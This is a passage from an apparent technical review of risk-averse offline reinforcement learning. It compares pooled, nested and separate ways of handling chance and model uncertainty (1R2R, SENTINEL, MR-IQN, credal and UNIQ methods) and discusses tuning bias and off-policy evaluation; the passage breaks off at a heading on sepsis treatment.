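Nested CVaR partly makes up for this because it adds a full penalty at every step, as if all the errors were in the same direction. The table shows how far each risk measure falls below the expected total when each of 100 undiscounted rewards has normally distributed uncertainty with a standard deviation of 1.

| Source of the uncertainty | Static CVaR at level 0.1 | Nested CVaR at level 0.1 | Nested CVaR at level 0.9 |
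|---|---|---|---|
| fresh noise at every step | 17.5 | 175.5 | 19.5 |
| one error that lasts all episode | 175.5 | 175.5 | 19.5 |

No single level of the nested measure matches the static target for both the lasting error and chance. At level 0.1, the measure matches the target for the lasting error but is ten times too cautious about chance. Raising the level to 0.9 nearly matches the target for chance but makes the measure nine times too lenient about the lasting error. These figures assume that the reweighting applies to every step, so they overstate the effect in 1R2R, which also trains on unweighted real data.

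Redrawing also removes any reason to learn during an episode. One pull of the untried machine should settle which version it is, but in the averaged environment the next pull is another coin flip. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, also applies CVaR to both kinds of uncertainty, but avoids this problem by updating the beliefs about the environment after each observation. Its method searches a tree of possible futures and recomputes the posterior at every node, so it works only on small problems. 1R2R keeps its posterior fixed, which makes it practical for robots.

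### When there is nothing left to penalise

In a deterministic environment with an accurate model, both $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_E$ are zero. All ten candidates are then the same state, so reweighting them has no effect, and 1R2R becomes ordinary model-based learning with rollouts of one or five steps.

Offline reinforcement learning faces a further danger besides model error and chance. Sims and colleagues showed that short rollouts can fail even with a perfect model, because the critic overrates edge-of-reach states. The penalty in 1R2R would not prevent this failure because it would vanish in that case, as would the penalties in MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE.

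With imperfect models, the reweighting offers some protection against an overrated state. If the critic mistakenly gives one of the ten candidates a value of 100, that candidate ranks highest and the reweighting discards it. If the models agree and all ten candidates lie in the overrated region, discarding the highest-ranked one barely helps. The version without risk aversion diverged on three D4RL datasets, and the critic overrating states could explain this as well as model error could. Running 1R2R with the true simulator would help distinguish the two explanations.

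### Comparisons and extensions since 2023

Several later studies of offline risk aversion compare their methods with ORAAC or CODAC but not with 1R2R. Fukazawa and colleagues tested RAMAC against six methods, including ORAAC and CODAC. Iwaki and Osogami used only CODAC. Moghimi and Ku describe 1R2R but chose model-free methods for comparison. They mention the computation that learned models require and the way the models' errors compound.

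Results on HIV treatment can be roughly compared, since TD3BC scored 35.8 in the worst 10% of episodes in the 1R2R experiments and 37.3 in those of Moghimi and Ku, which suggests that the two set-ups are similar. Moghimi and Ku's static risk measure raised this score to 43.7, while 1R2R reached 53.9. RAMBO scored 52.5, so much of 1R2R's advantage over the static measure appears to come from its learned model. The comparison therefore provides little evidence for choosing between static and dynamic risk.

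1R2R gives its five models equal weight throughout. One extension is to update the weights. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) trains a pool of 100 models, draws a smaller working ensemble from it, and weights the members equally at first, then updates those weights.

*RACER* (2024) applies the pooled approach to model-free learning, for a driving robot that learns online. It trains several distributional critics, pools their predicted returns and takes the CVaR of the mixture. If one critic predicts a return of 4 with certainty and another predicts 8 with certainty, the average of their separate CVaRs is 6, but the CVaR of the mixture at level 0.5 is 4. The difference of 2 comes entirely from the critics' disagreement. According to *RACER*, epistemic uncertainty contributes more to catastrophic failures during training, while aleatoric uncertainty dominates once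 the policy has converged. An offline agent has no such second phase because its dataset is fixed.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses a small offline driving task to isolate the effect of epistemic uncertainty on a CVaR objective. A short route crosses a hazardous cell that the dataset covers with only $k$ observations, while all other cells are well covered. One agent applies CVaR to the single best-fitting estimate of the crash probability. The other applies CVaR to a credal set, which is a set of plausible probability distributions, without averaging them as 1R2R would. With few observations of the hazard, only the second agent avoided the short route. With enough observations to estimate the crash probability well, both agents avoided it, because CVaR also counted the known risk.

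## Whether the two kinds of uncertainty should be combined

1R2R applies one risk measure to the combined uncertainty from chance and missing data, while CODAC has a separate setting for each. An agent can also measure the risk of outcomes within each plausible environment and then apply a second risk measure across the environments.

### Pooled, nested and separate designs

Let $G$ be the return and $M$ the environment, drawn from the posterior. The three objectives are

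$$\text{pooled: } \rho(G) \qquad \text{nested: } \rho_E\big(\rho_A(G \mid M)\big) \qquad \text{separate: } \mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda_A\sigma_A - \lambda_E\sigma_E.$$

The pooled design merges the return distributions of all the environments and applies $\rho$ to the result. In the nested design, $\rho_A$ reduces each environment's return distribution to one number, and $\rho_E$ measures the risk across those numbers. The separate design subtracts one penalty for the aleatoric deviation $\sigma_A$ and another for the epistemic deviation $\sigma_E$.

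Suppose returns are normal with standard deviation 3 in every environment, and the mean return varies between environments with standard deviation 4. For a normal distribution, CVaR at level 0.1 is 1.755 standard deviations below the mean.

| Design | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| pooled, level 0.1 | $1.755 \times \sqrt{3^2+4^2}$ | 8.8 |
| nested, level 0.1 twice | $1.755 \times 3 + 1.755 \times 4$ | 12.3 |
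| separate, weights 1 and 2 | $1 \times 3 + 2 \times 4$ | 11 |

The nested penalty is larger because it averages the worst 10% of returns within the worst 10% of environments. In the merged distribution, a return can fall in the worst 10% through bad luck, a bad environment or a milder combination of the two. For normal distributions like these, the nested design is the same as the separate one with both weights at 1.755. Different CVaR levels for $\rho_A$ and $\rho_E$ give different weights.

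Changing the level does not make the designs equivalent. A nested level of about 0.26 would lower the nested penalty to 8.8 here, matching the pooled penalty. But if the whole deviation of 5 came from ignorance, the pooled penalty would still be 8.8, while the nested penalty at that level would be about 6.3.

The nested design is also not always the more cautious one. Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, give an example in which a learner chooses between two actions. One always loses 1, and the other loses 2 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. At level 0.5, both have a CVaR of 1. The learner's dataset leads it to choose the first action a quarter of the time and the second otherwise. The merged losses are then 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 9/16, 4/16 and 3/16, and the worst half averages 1.25, so the merged CVaR is 1.25. The nested value is only 1,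 because both inner values are 1. The outer uncertainty in this example comes from the dataset the learner receives, but the arithmetic is the same for uncertain environments.

### The case for one measure

The main argument for combining the two kinds of uncertainty is that a loss is equally bad whichever kind caused it. A patient injured by a drug is just as badly off whether the doctor's model was wrong or the model was right and the patient was unlucky. An agent that aims to make large losses rare should therefore count losses from both sources together.

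Besbes and Rieger develop this argument for data-driven decisions in general. For example, a retailer with data from a slow year orders too little stock and runs out in an ordinary week. The shortage comes from an unrepresentative dataset, not a surge in demand, so a risk measure that covers only future demand would miss its cause. Besbes and Rieger therefore apply CVaR to the joint draw of dataset and outcome.

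They split the learner's shortfall, compared with someone who knows the true distribution, into two parts. The first is how much worse the learner's actions are on average when CVaR covers only the outcomes. The second is the extra tail risk that appears when CVaR covers all the possible datasets at once. This extra risk made up about 74% to 97% of the shortfall in their numerical examples. For a retailer facing uniformly distributed demand, it made up 76% with 110 observations and 95% with 1,630. With $n$ observations, the first part shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and the extra risk shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The extra risk is always zero for an agent that cares only about averages.

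*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* defends a related kind of pooling, across patients and outcomes. Averaging each patient's CVaR would let small risks for most patients offset large risks for a few, so the paper counts large errors across the whole population, whatever their source. But it keeps ignorance of the probabilities separate.

Pooling also needs only one parameter, which matters to an offline user who cannot test settings in the environment. However, the balance between the two kinds of uncertainty then depends on the scale of the ensemble's disagreement, which depends on its initial weights. If the ensemble gives an epistemic deviation of 2 instead of 4, the pooled penalty falls from 8.8 to 6.3. Setting the CVaR level to about 0.02 would restore the penalty, but would also raise the penalty on an equally noisy action with plenty of data from 5.3 to 7.3.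 Separate penalty weights for the two kinds of uncertainty would let the user correct the epistemic part alone, provided the user knew it was wrong.

The third argument is that the two kinds are hard to tell apart in practice, and a pooled objective does not require separating them. If an estimator wrongly attributes the whole variance of 25 to chance, the pooled penalty stays at 8.8, while the nested one falls from 12.3 to 8.8. Pooling protects only against misattribution. If all the members of an ensemble give the same wrong answer, the epistemic variance is missing from the total as well, and the pooled penalty falls to 5.3. Separating the two kinds may also be easier than it first seemed, since Wizgall and colleagues found that ensemble estimates were no more entangled than the true values.

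### The case for two settings

Pooling the two kinds of uncertainty, as 1R2R does, adds little penalty for a small epistemic uncertainty when aleatoric uncertainty is already high, and this can change the agent's choice. Suppose two actions both have an aleatoric standard deviation of 3. The first has plenty of data and averages 10. The second has an estimated average of 10.5 and an epistemic standard deviation of 1. At level 0.1, the pooled scores are 4.7 and 5.0, so the agent picks the second action. With nested scores of 4.7 and 3.5, it picks the first.

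For a single episode, the pooled choice is defensible. Adding an independent deviation of 1 to a deviation of 3 hardly changes the worst outcomes, so it should hardly matter to someone who cares only about those. But the agent also needs protection from overestimates, which grow with the epistemic deviation however noisy the outcomes are. Both actions are penalised heavily and equally for chance, so their penalties differ by only 0.28. That is far less than the overestimate of 1.54 in the earlier example with ten equally good actions and errors of this size. A correct posterior would remove the overestimate, so the objection is strongest when the posterior is a rough approximation.

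Chance also averages out over many episodes, while a wrong model does not. If $\bar G_n$ is the average return over $n$ independent episodes in the same environment, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar G_n) = \sigma_E^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{n}.$$

The table applies CVaR at level 0.1 to this average for two actions that a single episode cannot distinguish.

| Number of episodes | Penalty with $\sigma_A=3$, $\sigma_E=4$ | Penalty with $\sigma_A=4$, $\sigma_E=3$ |
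|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 7.0 | 5.3 |

A defender of pooling can accept this, because the table uses a single risk measure. That measure has to cover all the episodes the policy will run, which 1R2R's step-by-step measure does not. Averaging over episodes also makes sense only if gains in one can make up for losses in another. This is true for a delivery company, which can offset a late parcel against an early one, but not in medicine, where one patient's recovery doesn't make up for harm to another.

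The answer also depends on whether the repetitions share a dataset. Besbes and Rieger describe a company that repeats the whole process with a fresh dataset each time, so its estimation errors average out as well. If a single learned action is instead used repeatedly, the observed CVaR approaches that action's own outcome risk, regardless of what other datasets might have produced. Someone who trains one policy on one dataset is in this second position, and any error in the dataset affects every episode.

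Such a user may reasonably be neutral to chance but wary of ignorance. Pooled CVaR cannot express this attitude, because every level below 1 penalises both kinds of uncertainty. The separate design can express it with $\lambda_A = 0$, and the nested design can if $\rho_A$ is the ordinary average. Bayesians reply that an agent with a correct posterior only lowers its expected return by penalising ignorance.

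Finally, more data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. Actions with aleatoric and epistemic deviations of 3 and 4, 4 and 3, or 5 and 0 all have a pooled penalty of 8.8. Unlimited data on the relevant actions would leave penalties of 5.3, 7.0 and 8.8 respectively, so someone deciding whether to collect more data needs to know which case applies. This is a good reason to estimate the two kinds separately, but a weaker reason to optimise them separately, because a user can report both numbers and still train on the pooled objective.

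### Is ambiguity aversion rational?

Decision theorists have argued for decades over whether a rational agent may treat ignorance differently from chance. The standard example is Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn explains this. Preferring the known urn when red wins implies that red has a probability below one half in the unknown urn, and preferring it when black wins implies the same for black, but the two probabilities must add up to 1.

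Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, represent such preferences by

$$\mathbb{E}_{M}\Big[\,\varphi\big(\mathbb{E}[\,u(G) \mid M\,]\big)\Big].$$

The utility function $u$ expresses the attitude to chance, and $\varphi$ (here any increasing function, not the normal density) expresses the attitude to ignorance. The beliefs about $M$ are specified separately from both. If $\varphi$ is a straight line, the formula reduces to expected utility over the merged distribution, which is a pooled objective. If $\varphi$ is concave, the agent is averse to ambiguity. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) explains that a concave $\varphi$ acts on the expected utilities of the possible environments just as a concave $u$ acts on outcomes. Klibanoff and colleagues show that, as ambiguity aversion goes to infinity, the limit is the worst-case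 rule, which maximises the lowest expected utility over a given set of environments.

In the slot machine example, with $u(x) = x$ and $\varphi(x) = \sqrt{x}$, the erratic machine is worth a sure 5 coins because its average is known. The untried machine averages either 0 or 10 coins, so the formula gives $\tfrac12\sqrt{0} + \tfrac12\sqrt{10} \approx 1.58$, which is equivalent to a sure 2.5 coins. If $u$ is the square root and $\varphi$ is linear instead, both machines are worth a sure 2.5 coins.

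A long-standing objection is that an ambiguity-averse agent may abandon its own plans. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A ball is drawn, and the agent wins if it is yellow. The agent must also name red or black as a second winning colour. An agent that maximises its worst-case chance of winning plans to name black, which makes that chance exactly two thirds. With red, it could be as low as one third. Now the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. The probability of red is then between one third and 1, and that of black between 0 and two thirds, so the agent switches to red. An agent that always switches in this way wins on red or yellow, which is the bet it originally rejected.

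An agent that maximised expected utility under a single set of probabilities would not reverse its plan like this. The objection has limited force for offline learning, though, because an agent whose policy is fixed before deployment cannot switch plans. Static CVaR can also lead to reversals when every probability is known, as the two-round game showed, so time-inconsistency is not specific to ambiguity aversion.

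Economists still dispute the details. In 2010 Epstein used variants of Ellsberg's bets to criticise the smooth model, and *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* replies that these bets pose no difficulty for it. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the smooth model from axioms about preferences and study the special case in which the agent believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. These foundations show that an agent can be wary of ignorance and still have coherent preferences, but not that it ought to be wary. Someone who accepts the Bayesian axioms will still see this wariness as a mistake.

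### A utility function over environments

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use an objective of the same form as the smooth model, with a linear $u$ and an exponential $\varphi$:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_{M}\Big[e^{\,\beta\, \mathbb{E}[G \mid M]}\Big].$$

When $\beta$ is negative, the agent is averse to uncertainty that comes from ignorance but neutral to uncertainty that comes from chance. At $\beta = -0.6$, the erratic machine scores 5 and the untried machine scores 1.15.

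They contrast this with a version that applies the utility function to the return itself, which they describe as sensitive only to chance. But averaging the utility of the return over environments is the same as averaging it over the merged distribution, so this version combines both kinds of uncertainty and would give both machines a score of 1.15.

The experiments give little support to either design. On a small grid, the risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically. In an option-pricing task, the agent with $\beta = -0.001$ was overly cautious, while those with $-0.01$ and $-0.1$ behaved much like an ordinary risk-neutral agent. In theory, the agent with $-0.001$ should have been the least cautious of the three. In both tasks the agents also kept learning from interaction, which reduced their epistemic uncertainty.

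Risk measures over environments are also hard to optimise. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) study objectives of the form $\rho(\mathbb{E}[G \mid M])$. They prove that, among risk measures that depend only on the distribution and meet mild further conditions, ordinary step-by-step planning works for only three: the worst case, the best case and the average. It therefore does not work for CVaR over environments.

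Maximising the average return over several possible environments is NP-hard if one environment applies for the whole episode, but dynamic programming solves the problem efficiently if a new one is drawn at every step. 1R2R redraws the model at each step, so it benefits from this simplification.

Benyamine and colleagues mention three ways around the restriction: adding information to the state, adjusting the policy directly by gradient descent, and nesting the risk measure at every step. Ma, Chen and Xu (2024), in *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control and Markov Decision Processes*, combine the first and the third. Their agent includes its posterior in the state, and at every step it applies one risk measure to outcomes and another to the posterior. In a simulated betting problem, its results varied less than those of standard risk-averse and robust methods, particularly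 when there were few historical records. However, the planning problem is much larger, because the agent has to plan for every belief it might later hold.

### SENTINEL's composite risk

*SENTINEL* applies the nested design to an agent that learns online. The agent has four distributional critics, each trained on a random subset that averages a third of the data. For every action, it calculates the CVaR of each critic's return distribution, then weights the critics and takes the CVaR of those four numbers. It chooses the action with the highest result.

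The main test was a simulated five-lane motorway with ten other cars, where an episode ended after a crash or 40 time steps. The table gives averages over 20 training runs.

| Method | Mean return | Worst 25% of returns | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENTINEL, risk-neutral | 26.6 | 20.9 | 617 |
| SENTINEL, additive | 26.8 | 21.5 | 646 |
| SENTINEL, nested | 27.4 | 24.2 | 341 |
| variance penalties of Clements and colleagues | 24.5 | 16.9 | 1,061 |

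Nesting nearly halved the number of crashes without lowering the mean return. This is good evidence for penalising disagreement between critics, at least while a program is still learning, but weaker evidence against the other designs, because the comparison did not include a pooled version.

The additive version is not a fair test of separate penalties either. *SENTINEL* proves that nesting penalises at least as much as adding, but the additive formula in the proof takes a plain average over environments, so it does not penalise ignorance. In the normal example, it gives a penalty of 5.3, all of it for chance. Adding a penalty for chance to one for ignorance, each with a weight of 1.755, would give 12.3, the same as nesting.

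The paper also supports nesting with a simulation in which the merged distribution is a mixture of 100 normal distributions. The nested estimate was closer than the additive one to the mixture's CVaR, which is the pooled value. But this test measures accuracy against the pooled value, which an agent could calculate directly if that were its objective. In the normal example, both estimates differ from the pooled value by 3.5, one above and the other below.

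### The worst plausible return distribution

Yoo and Woo (2025), in *Model Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart, but use the worst case as the outer measure. Their offline method, MR-IQN, trains several distributional critics and scores an action as follows:

1. Take the lowest mean and the largest standard deviation that any critic predicts.
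2. Merge the critics' quantiles into one distribution, and find the critic that lies furthest from it. The distance compares matching quantiles.
3. Consider every return distribution that has the mean and deviation from step 1 and lies within that distance of the most pessimistic critic. The score is the worst risk among them.

Training then adjusts the policy to improve this score while keeping its actions close to the recorded ones. The set is small when the critics agree, which brings the score close to the ordinary risk, and it widens as they disagree more.

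The formula limits how much the third step can add. For a given mean and standard deviation, the lowest possible CVaR at level 0.5 is one standard deviation below the mean, and a normal distribution's CVaR is 0.80 standard deviations below. At level 0.1, these distances grow to 3 and 1.755 standard deviations. Yoo and Woo used level 0.5 in their main tests, so much of the caution there may come from the first step.

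The table compares MR-IQN with the same algorithm without the worst-case calculation. Each cell gives the mean return, then the average of the worst half.

| Task | Without the worst case | MR-IQN |
|---|---|---|
| currency trading with high leverage | 2,103 / 454 | 2,538 / 557 |
| share trading | 80.5 / 30.9 | 74.8 / 31.2 |
| drone flying in wind | 412 / 266 | 431 / 291 |

The drone reached its goal in 88% of flights instead of 82%, and collided in 12% instead of 15%. The currency result's improvement of 103 in the worst half, which looks like the largest gain, is smaller than the standard deviation of 173 across MR-IQN's five training runs. With the Wang risk measure, the corresponding score rose from 1,308 to 1,640, an increase well above the variation between runs.

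Building the critics' training targets from a truncated mixture of all their quantiles mattered more than the worst-case calculation. By itself, it raised the worst-half currency score from 154 to 476, while the worst-case calculation by itself raised it only to 278. Since that mixture pools the critics, the results do not clearly favour keeping the two kinds of uncertainty separate. On D4RL locomotion, MR-IQN averaged 68.6 and 1R2R averaged 67.8, but those tasks contain almost no randomness, so they barely test whether separating it from ignorance helps.

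### Two settings in the driving task

The credal method has two explicit settings. The CVaR level $\tau$ controls caution about outcomes, and a threshold $\alpha$ controls caution about the probabilities themselves. The agent treats a crash probability as plausible if it explains the data at least $\alpha$ times as well as the best-fitting one. After $k$ visits to a cell without a crash, the highest plausible probability is

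$$1 - \alpha^{1/k}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.15$, this is 0.85 after one visit, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. The agent plans for the highest crash probability in each range.

In the offline driving task, the short road takes 8 steps and crosses three hazardous cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash. About 27% of drives on this road crash, but its average return is still 20.4. The detour takes 26 steps and always returns 14. The researchers generated 150 datasets for each amount of hazard data, and each agent drove its planned route 1,000 times per dataset. With $\tau = 0.1$, the credal agent took the detour every time and never crashed.

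On a larger map, the short road crossed twelve hazardous cells, and about 13.5% of drives along it ended in a crash. The agent that applied CVaR to its best estimate of the crash probabilities took this road when it had 67 or fewer observations per hazardous cell, took it for 73% of datasets with 90 observations, and avoided it with 167 or more. The credal agent avoided the road at every dataset size.

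Planning for the worst case in every cell also has a drawback, because small uncertainties add up along a route. Even though the dataset contained 1,000 crash-free visits to each safe cell, the agent still had to allow for a crash probability of up to 4.6% on the detour. With much less data on the safe cells, the detour would have looked dangerous too.

In a simulated triage task from the same paper, the penalty for ignorance shrank as data accumulated. Sending a patient with sepsis home was the costliest mistake. When the training data held only about 6 septic patients with atypical symptoms, the credal method lowered the average cost of the worst 10% of decisions from the ordinary model's 10.2 to 6.7, but raised the mean cost from 1.63 to 1.97. With 30 such patients, the ordinary model's average for the worst 10% fell to 7.4, close to the credal method's 6.5.

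The driving task does not show what a second setting adds over a pooled objective, because caution about chance and caution about ignorance both favour the detour. Even with the crash probabilities known exactly, the detour has the higher CVaR at every level below about 0.65. A sharper test would set $\tau$ to 1, which makes the agent neutral to chance, and leave $\alpha$ at 0.15. This agent would take the detour after one observation of each hazardous cell, but with unlimited data it would take the short road and earn 20.4 instead of 14. An agent with a pooled CVaR at level 0.1 would take the detour in both cases.

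## Setting the degree of caution and testing the result

Every method described so far has a setting that controls how cautious the policy is. In SAC-N it is the number of critics, in MOPO the penalty weight and in 1R2R the CVaR level. Most published scores come from trying several values in a simulator and keeping the best one, but someone who has only a dataset cannot do this in the real environment.

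### Tuning in the simulator

The 1R2R team tried six combinations of CVaR level and rollout length on each dataset, ran the resulting policies in the simulator and kept the best combination. They tuned the competing methods the same way, but tried only two settings for CQL and one for TD3BC.

The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, for the same reason that the highest of several value estimates does. Suppose six settings are equally good and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the runs used to select a setting also supply the published score, that score will be about 6 points too high on average, while a method with only one setting will have no such selection bias.

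*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers rarely report how many test episodes they used for tuning. Published scores therefore reflect tuning effort as well as algorithm quality, and are often not comparable.

Limited tuning can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose method A has three settings that return 10, 50 and 90, and method B has three that return 55, 60 and 65. A user who tests one setting at random would get 50 on average from A and 60 from B. A user who tests two at random and keeps the better one would average 77 from A and 63 from B. A paper that reports each method's best setting would list 90 for A and 65 for B.

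*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2021) reports such reversals in published data. The table gives the expected return on a Hopper task when the user tests a given number of policies and keeps the best.

| Method | 1 policy | 3 policies | 8 policies | 30 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| imitation of recorded actions | 1,794 | 2,179 | only 3 settings | only 3 settings |
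| CQL | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| BCQ | 1,325 | 1,742 | 1,986 | only 12 settings |
| MOPO | 11 | 24 | 46 | 78 |

Plain imitation was the best choice for anyone who could test no more than four policies. It was also competitive in energy management, share trading and industrial control when only a few policies could be tested.

Jackson and colleagues measure the tuning budget in test episodes rather than policies. They give each method one range of settings for all datasets, train 20 policies with random settings from that range, draw eight of them and divide a fixed number of episodes among the eight. The method's score is the true average return of the policy that looks best after those episodes. No method led on all nine datasets. Outside the locomotion tasks, MOPO and MOReL never ranked above sixth out of ten, regardless of the number of episodes.

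Testing more policies sometimes led to a worse choice. On the medium Hopper data, some policies had lower average returns than others but higher returns in their best episodes. If one policy always returns 90 and another returns 100 in 70% of episodes and 20 in the rest, comparing them on one episode each favours the second policy 70% of the time, although its average return is only 76. Tuning on a handful of episodes can therefore undo risk-averse training by selecting policies with variable returns.

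### Estimating a policy's value from recorded data

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would do from data that another policy collected. Importance sampling does this by reweighting the recorded returns $G_i$ of $n$ episodes:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}\right) G_i.$$

Suppose doctors chose between two treatments at random ten times for each patient, and the new policy always chooses the first. On average, only one record in 1,024 matches the policy. A matching record gets a weight of 1,024 and all others get 0. A dataset of 1,000 patients has a 38% chance of containing no match.

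Fitted Q evaluation avoids these products by repeating the Bellman update for a fixed policy. It still has to extrapolate when the policy takes actions missing from the data, and choosing the candidate with the highest estimate again favours overestimates. It also needs tuning, and *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) chose among 24 configurations of it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* that off-policy evaluation methods have either exponentially large variance or settings of their own.

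Reusing the critic from training takes less work. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when to hold buses at stops, ranked policies by the critic's average value in the last round of training. This is risky for choosing a penalty weight, because a heavier penalty lowers the critic's values even if the policy stays the same. The least cautious setting would then rank highest.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov compared several ways of selecting policies offline and found that none was best in every case. Picking at random sometimes worked just as well when only a few policies could be tested online.

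*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) introduces SOReL, which trains a policy across an ensemble of environment models and uses the policy's median simulated return to forecast its real return. SOReL tunes the models using an estimate of how far their predictions are from the true dynamics, a quantity that also bounds the policy's loss. On simulated robots, the average error of the forecasts was less than a quarter of that of fitted Q evaluation. A companion method, TOReL, tunes other offline algorithms and did about as well as, or better than, tuning by interaction with the environment.

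These are encouraging results, but held-out records can only check predictions where the behaviour policy went.

### Conformal calibration in UNIQ

*UNIQ* varies caution from state to state and uses held-out data to set its scale. The method builds on IQL, which learns a state value $V(s)$ from recorded actions alone by minimising

$$\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}(\delta < 0)\big|\,\delta^2, \qquad \delta = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

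At $\tau = 0.5$, $V(s)$ is the average value of the recorded actions. As $\tau$ approaches 1, it approaches the value of the best of them, so a lower $\tau$ is more cautious. UNIQ sets $\tau$ as follows:

1. Set aside 20% of the recorded transitions.
2. Train three value networks on the rest, and measure their standard deviation $\sigma(s)$ in each state.
3. With $\bar V$ for the networks' mean, compute the gap $|r + \gamma \bar V(s') - \bar V(s)|$ for every held-out transition. Let $\hat q$ be the 90th percentile of these gaps.
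4. Divide the disagreement by this scale, $u(s) = \sigma(s)/\hat q$.
5. Lower $\tau$ as $u$ rises. On most datasets, $\tau$ is 0.90 at $u = 0$, 0.70 at $u = 1$ and 0.50 at $u = 2$.
6. Train the Q-function towards $r + \gamma[\bar V(s') - \kappa\,\sigma(s')]$, where $\kappa$ is a further penalty weight.

The percentile comes from conformal prediction, which bounds errors without assuming a particular distribution. $\hat q$ is the $\lceil 0.9(n+1) \rceil$-th smallest gap among $n$ held-out transitions. A new transition from the same source has a gap of at most $\hat q$ with probability at least 90%.

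This guarantee holds on average over the dataset's transitions, so the 10% of failures could all occur in the same rarely visited states. It does not extend to the states that the learned policy reaches. Values can also be inaccurate when the gap is small. If every value were 10 too high, the gap would change by at most 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

The disagreement $\sigma(s)$, which determines the caution, has no guarantee. According to an appendix, $\sigma(s)$ exceeds $\hat q$ in at most 10% of familiar states, but the proof contains only an argument that disagreement and gaps tend to be large in the same places. If the three networks are wrong by −10, 0 and 10 in every state, their mean is exactly right, so in a deterministic task the gaps could all be 0 while $\sigma(s)$ is 8.2 everywhere. The main text makes a weaker claim, that $\hat q$ is a scale factor for each task.

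The gaps also include randomness in the outcomes. If a payout is 0 or 10 coins with equal probability and the critic correctly predicts the mean of 5, the gap is still 5. With $\hat q = 5$, a disagreement of 4 coins gives $u = 0.8$ and $\tau = 0.79$. In a deterministic task with $\hat q = 0.5$, the same disagreement gives $u = 8$ and $\tau = 0.50$. UNIQ is therefore less cautious about missing data where outcomes are noisy, a weakness it shares with pooled risk measures.

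On nine D4RL datasets, UNIQ averaged 85.2, compared with 81.6 for IQL, 89.7 for ReBRAC (a policy-constraint method) and 92.9 for EDAC. It beat IQL on every dataset, by 0.1 to 8.1 points. The scores for the other methods come from earlier publications.

The ablations leave it unclear whether calibration caused the gain. On four datasets, with one training run each, the full method averaged 59.4. A version with a single value network averaged 59.1, even though $\sigma(s)$ is zero everywhere when there is no second network to compare. *UNIQ* credits calibration with raising the Hopper medium-replay score from 16.1 to 59.3, but the two runs also differed in $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 1$ in both, the calibrated version scored 13.7.

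The choice of $\kappa$ mattered more. On that dataset, the score fell from 58.1 at $\kappa = 0$ to 47.5 at $\kappa = 0.5$ and 13.7 at $\kappa = 1$. The main text says that $\kappa$ was chosen for each task using held-out data, but the appendix says it was chosen using benchmark scores, which come from the simulator. Calibration therefore did not remove the need to tune the degree of caution.

### What test episodes can show

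Running a policy in the environment avoids these estimation problems, but the environment limits what the test can show. In deterministic environments, such as D4RL's robot tasks, aversion to randomness cannot change which policy is best. High scores there also may not carry over to random environments. In the 1R2R experiments, IQL scored 94.7 on D4RL's medium-replay Hopper data but −0.5 on a version with moderate wind.

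Random environments need many test episodes. CVaR at level 0.1 from 100 episodes is the average of just ten returns. With $q_\alpha$ for the $\alpha$-quantile of the return, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big[\max(q_\alpha - G,\,0)\big]}{n}}.$$

If returns are normal with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of this estimate is 3.9 points, compared with 2 for the mean. The 95% margin of error is about ±7.5 points, or ±10.7 for the difference between two policies. Halving either margin takes four times as many episodes.

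Rare disasters make the estimate much less accurate. Suppose 5% of episodes return 0 and the rest return 100, so that the true CVaR is 50. Each disaster among the 100 test episodes lowers the estimate by 10 points. The estimate is therefore 80 with two disasters and 10 with nine, and about 7% of tests have fewer than two or more than nine. The estimated mean is usually within 4 points of the true mean of 95.

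Small tests also bias the CVaR estimate. In the wind experiments, the 1R2R team averaged the worst two of every 20 episodes. For normally distributed returns with a standard deviation of 20, this overstates the CVaR by about 2.3 points. The team repeated the test, which reduces the noise but not the bias.

The average return is easier to measure, but it can hide poor worst cases, as TD3BC's average did in the currency task. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise showed with *MedGym*, its simulated treatment benchmark, that effectiveness and safety do not always improve together.

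### Sepsis treatment without a simulator

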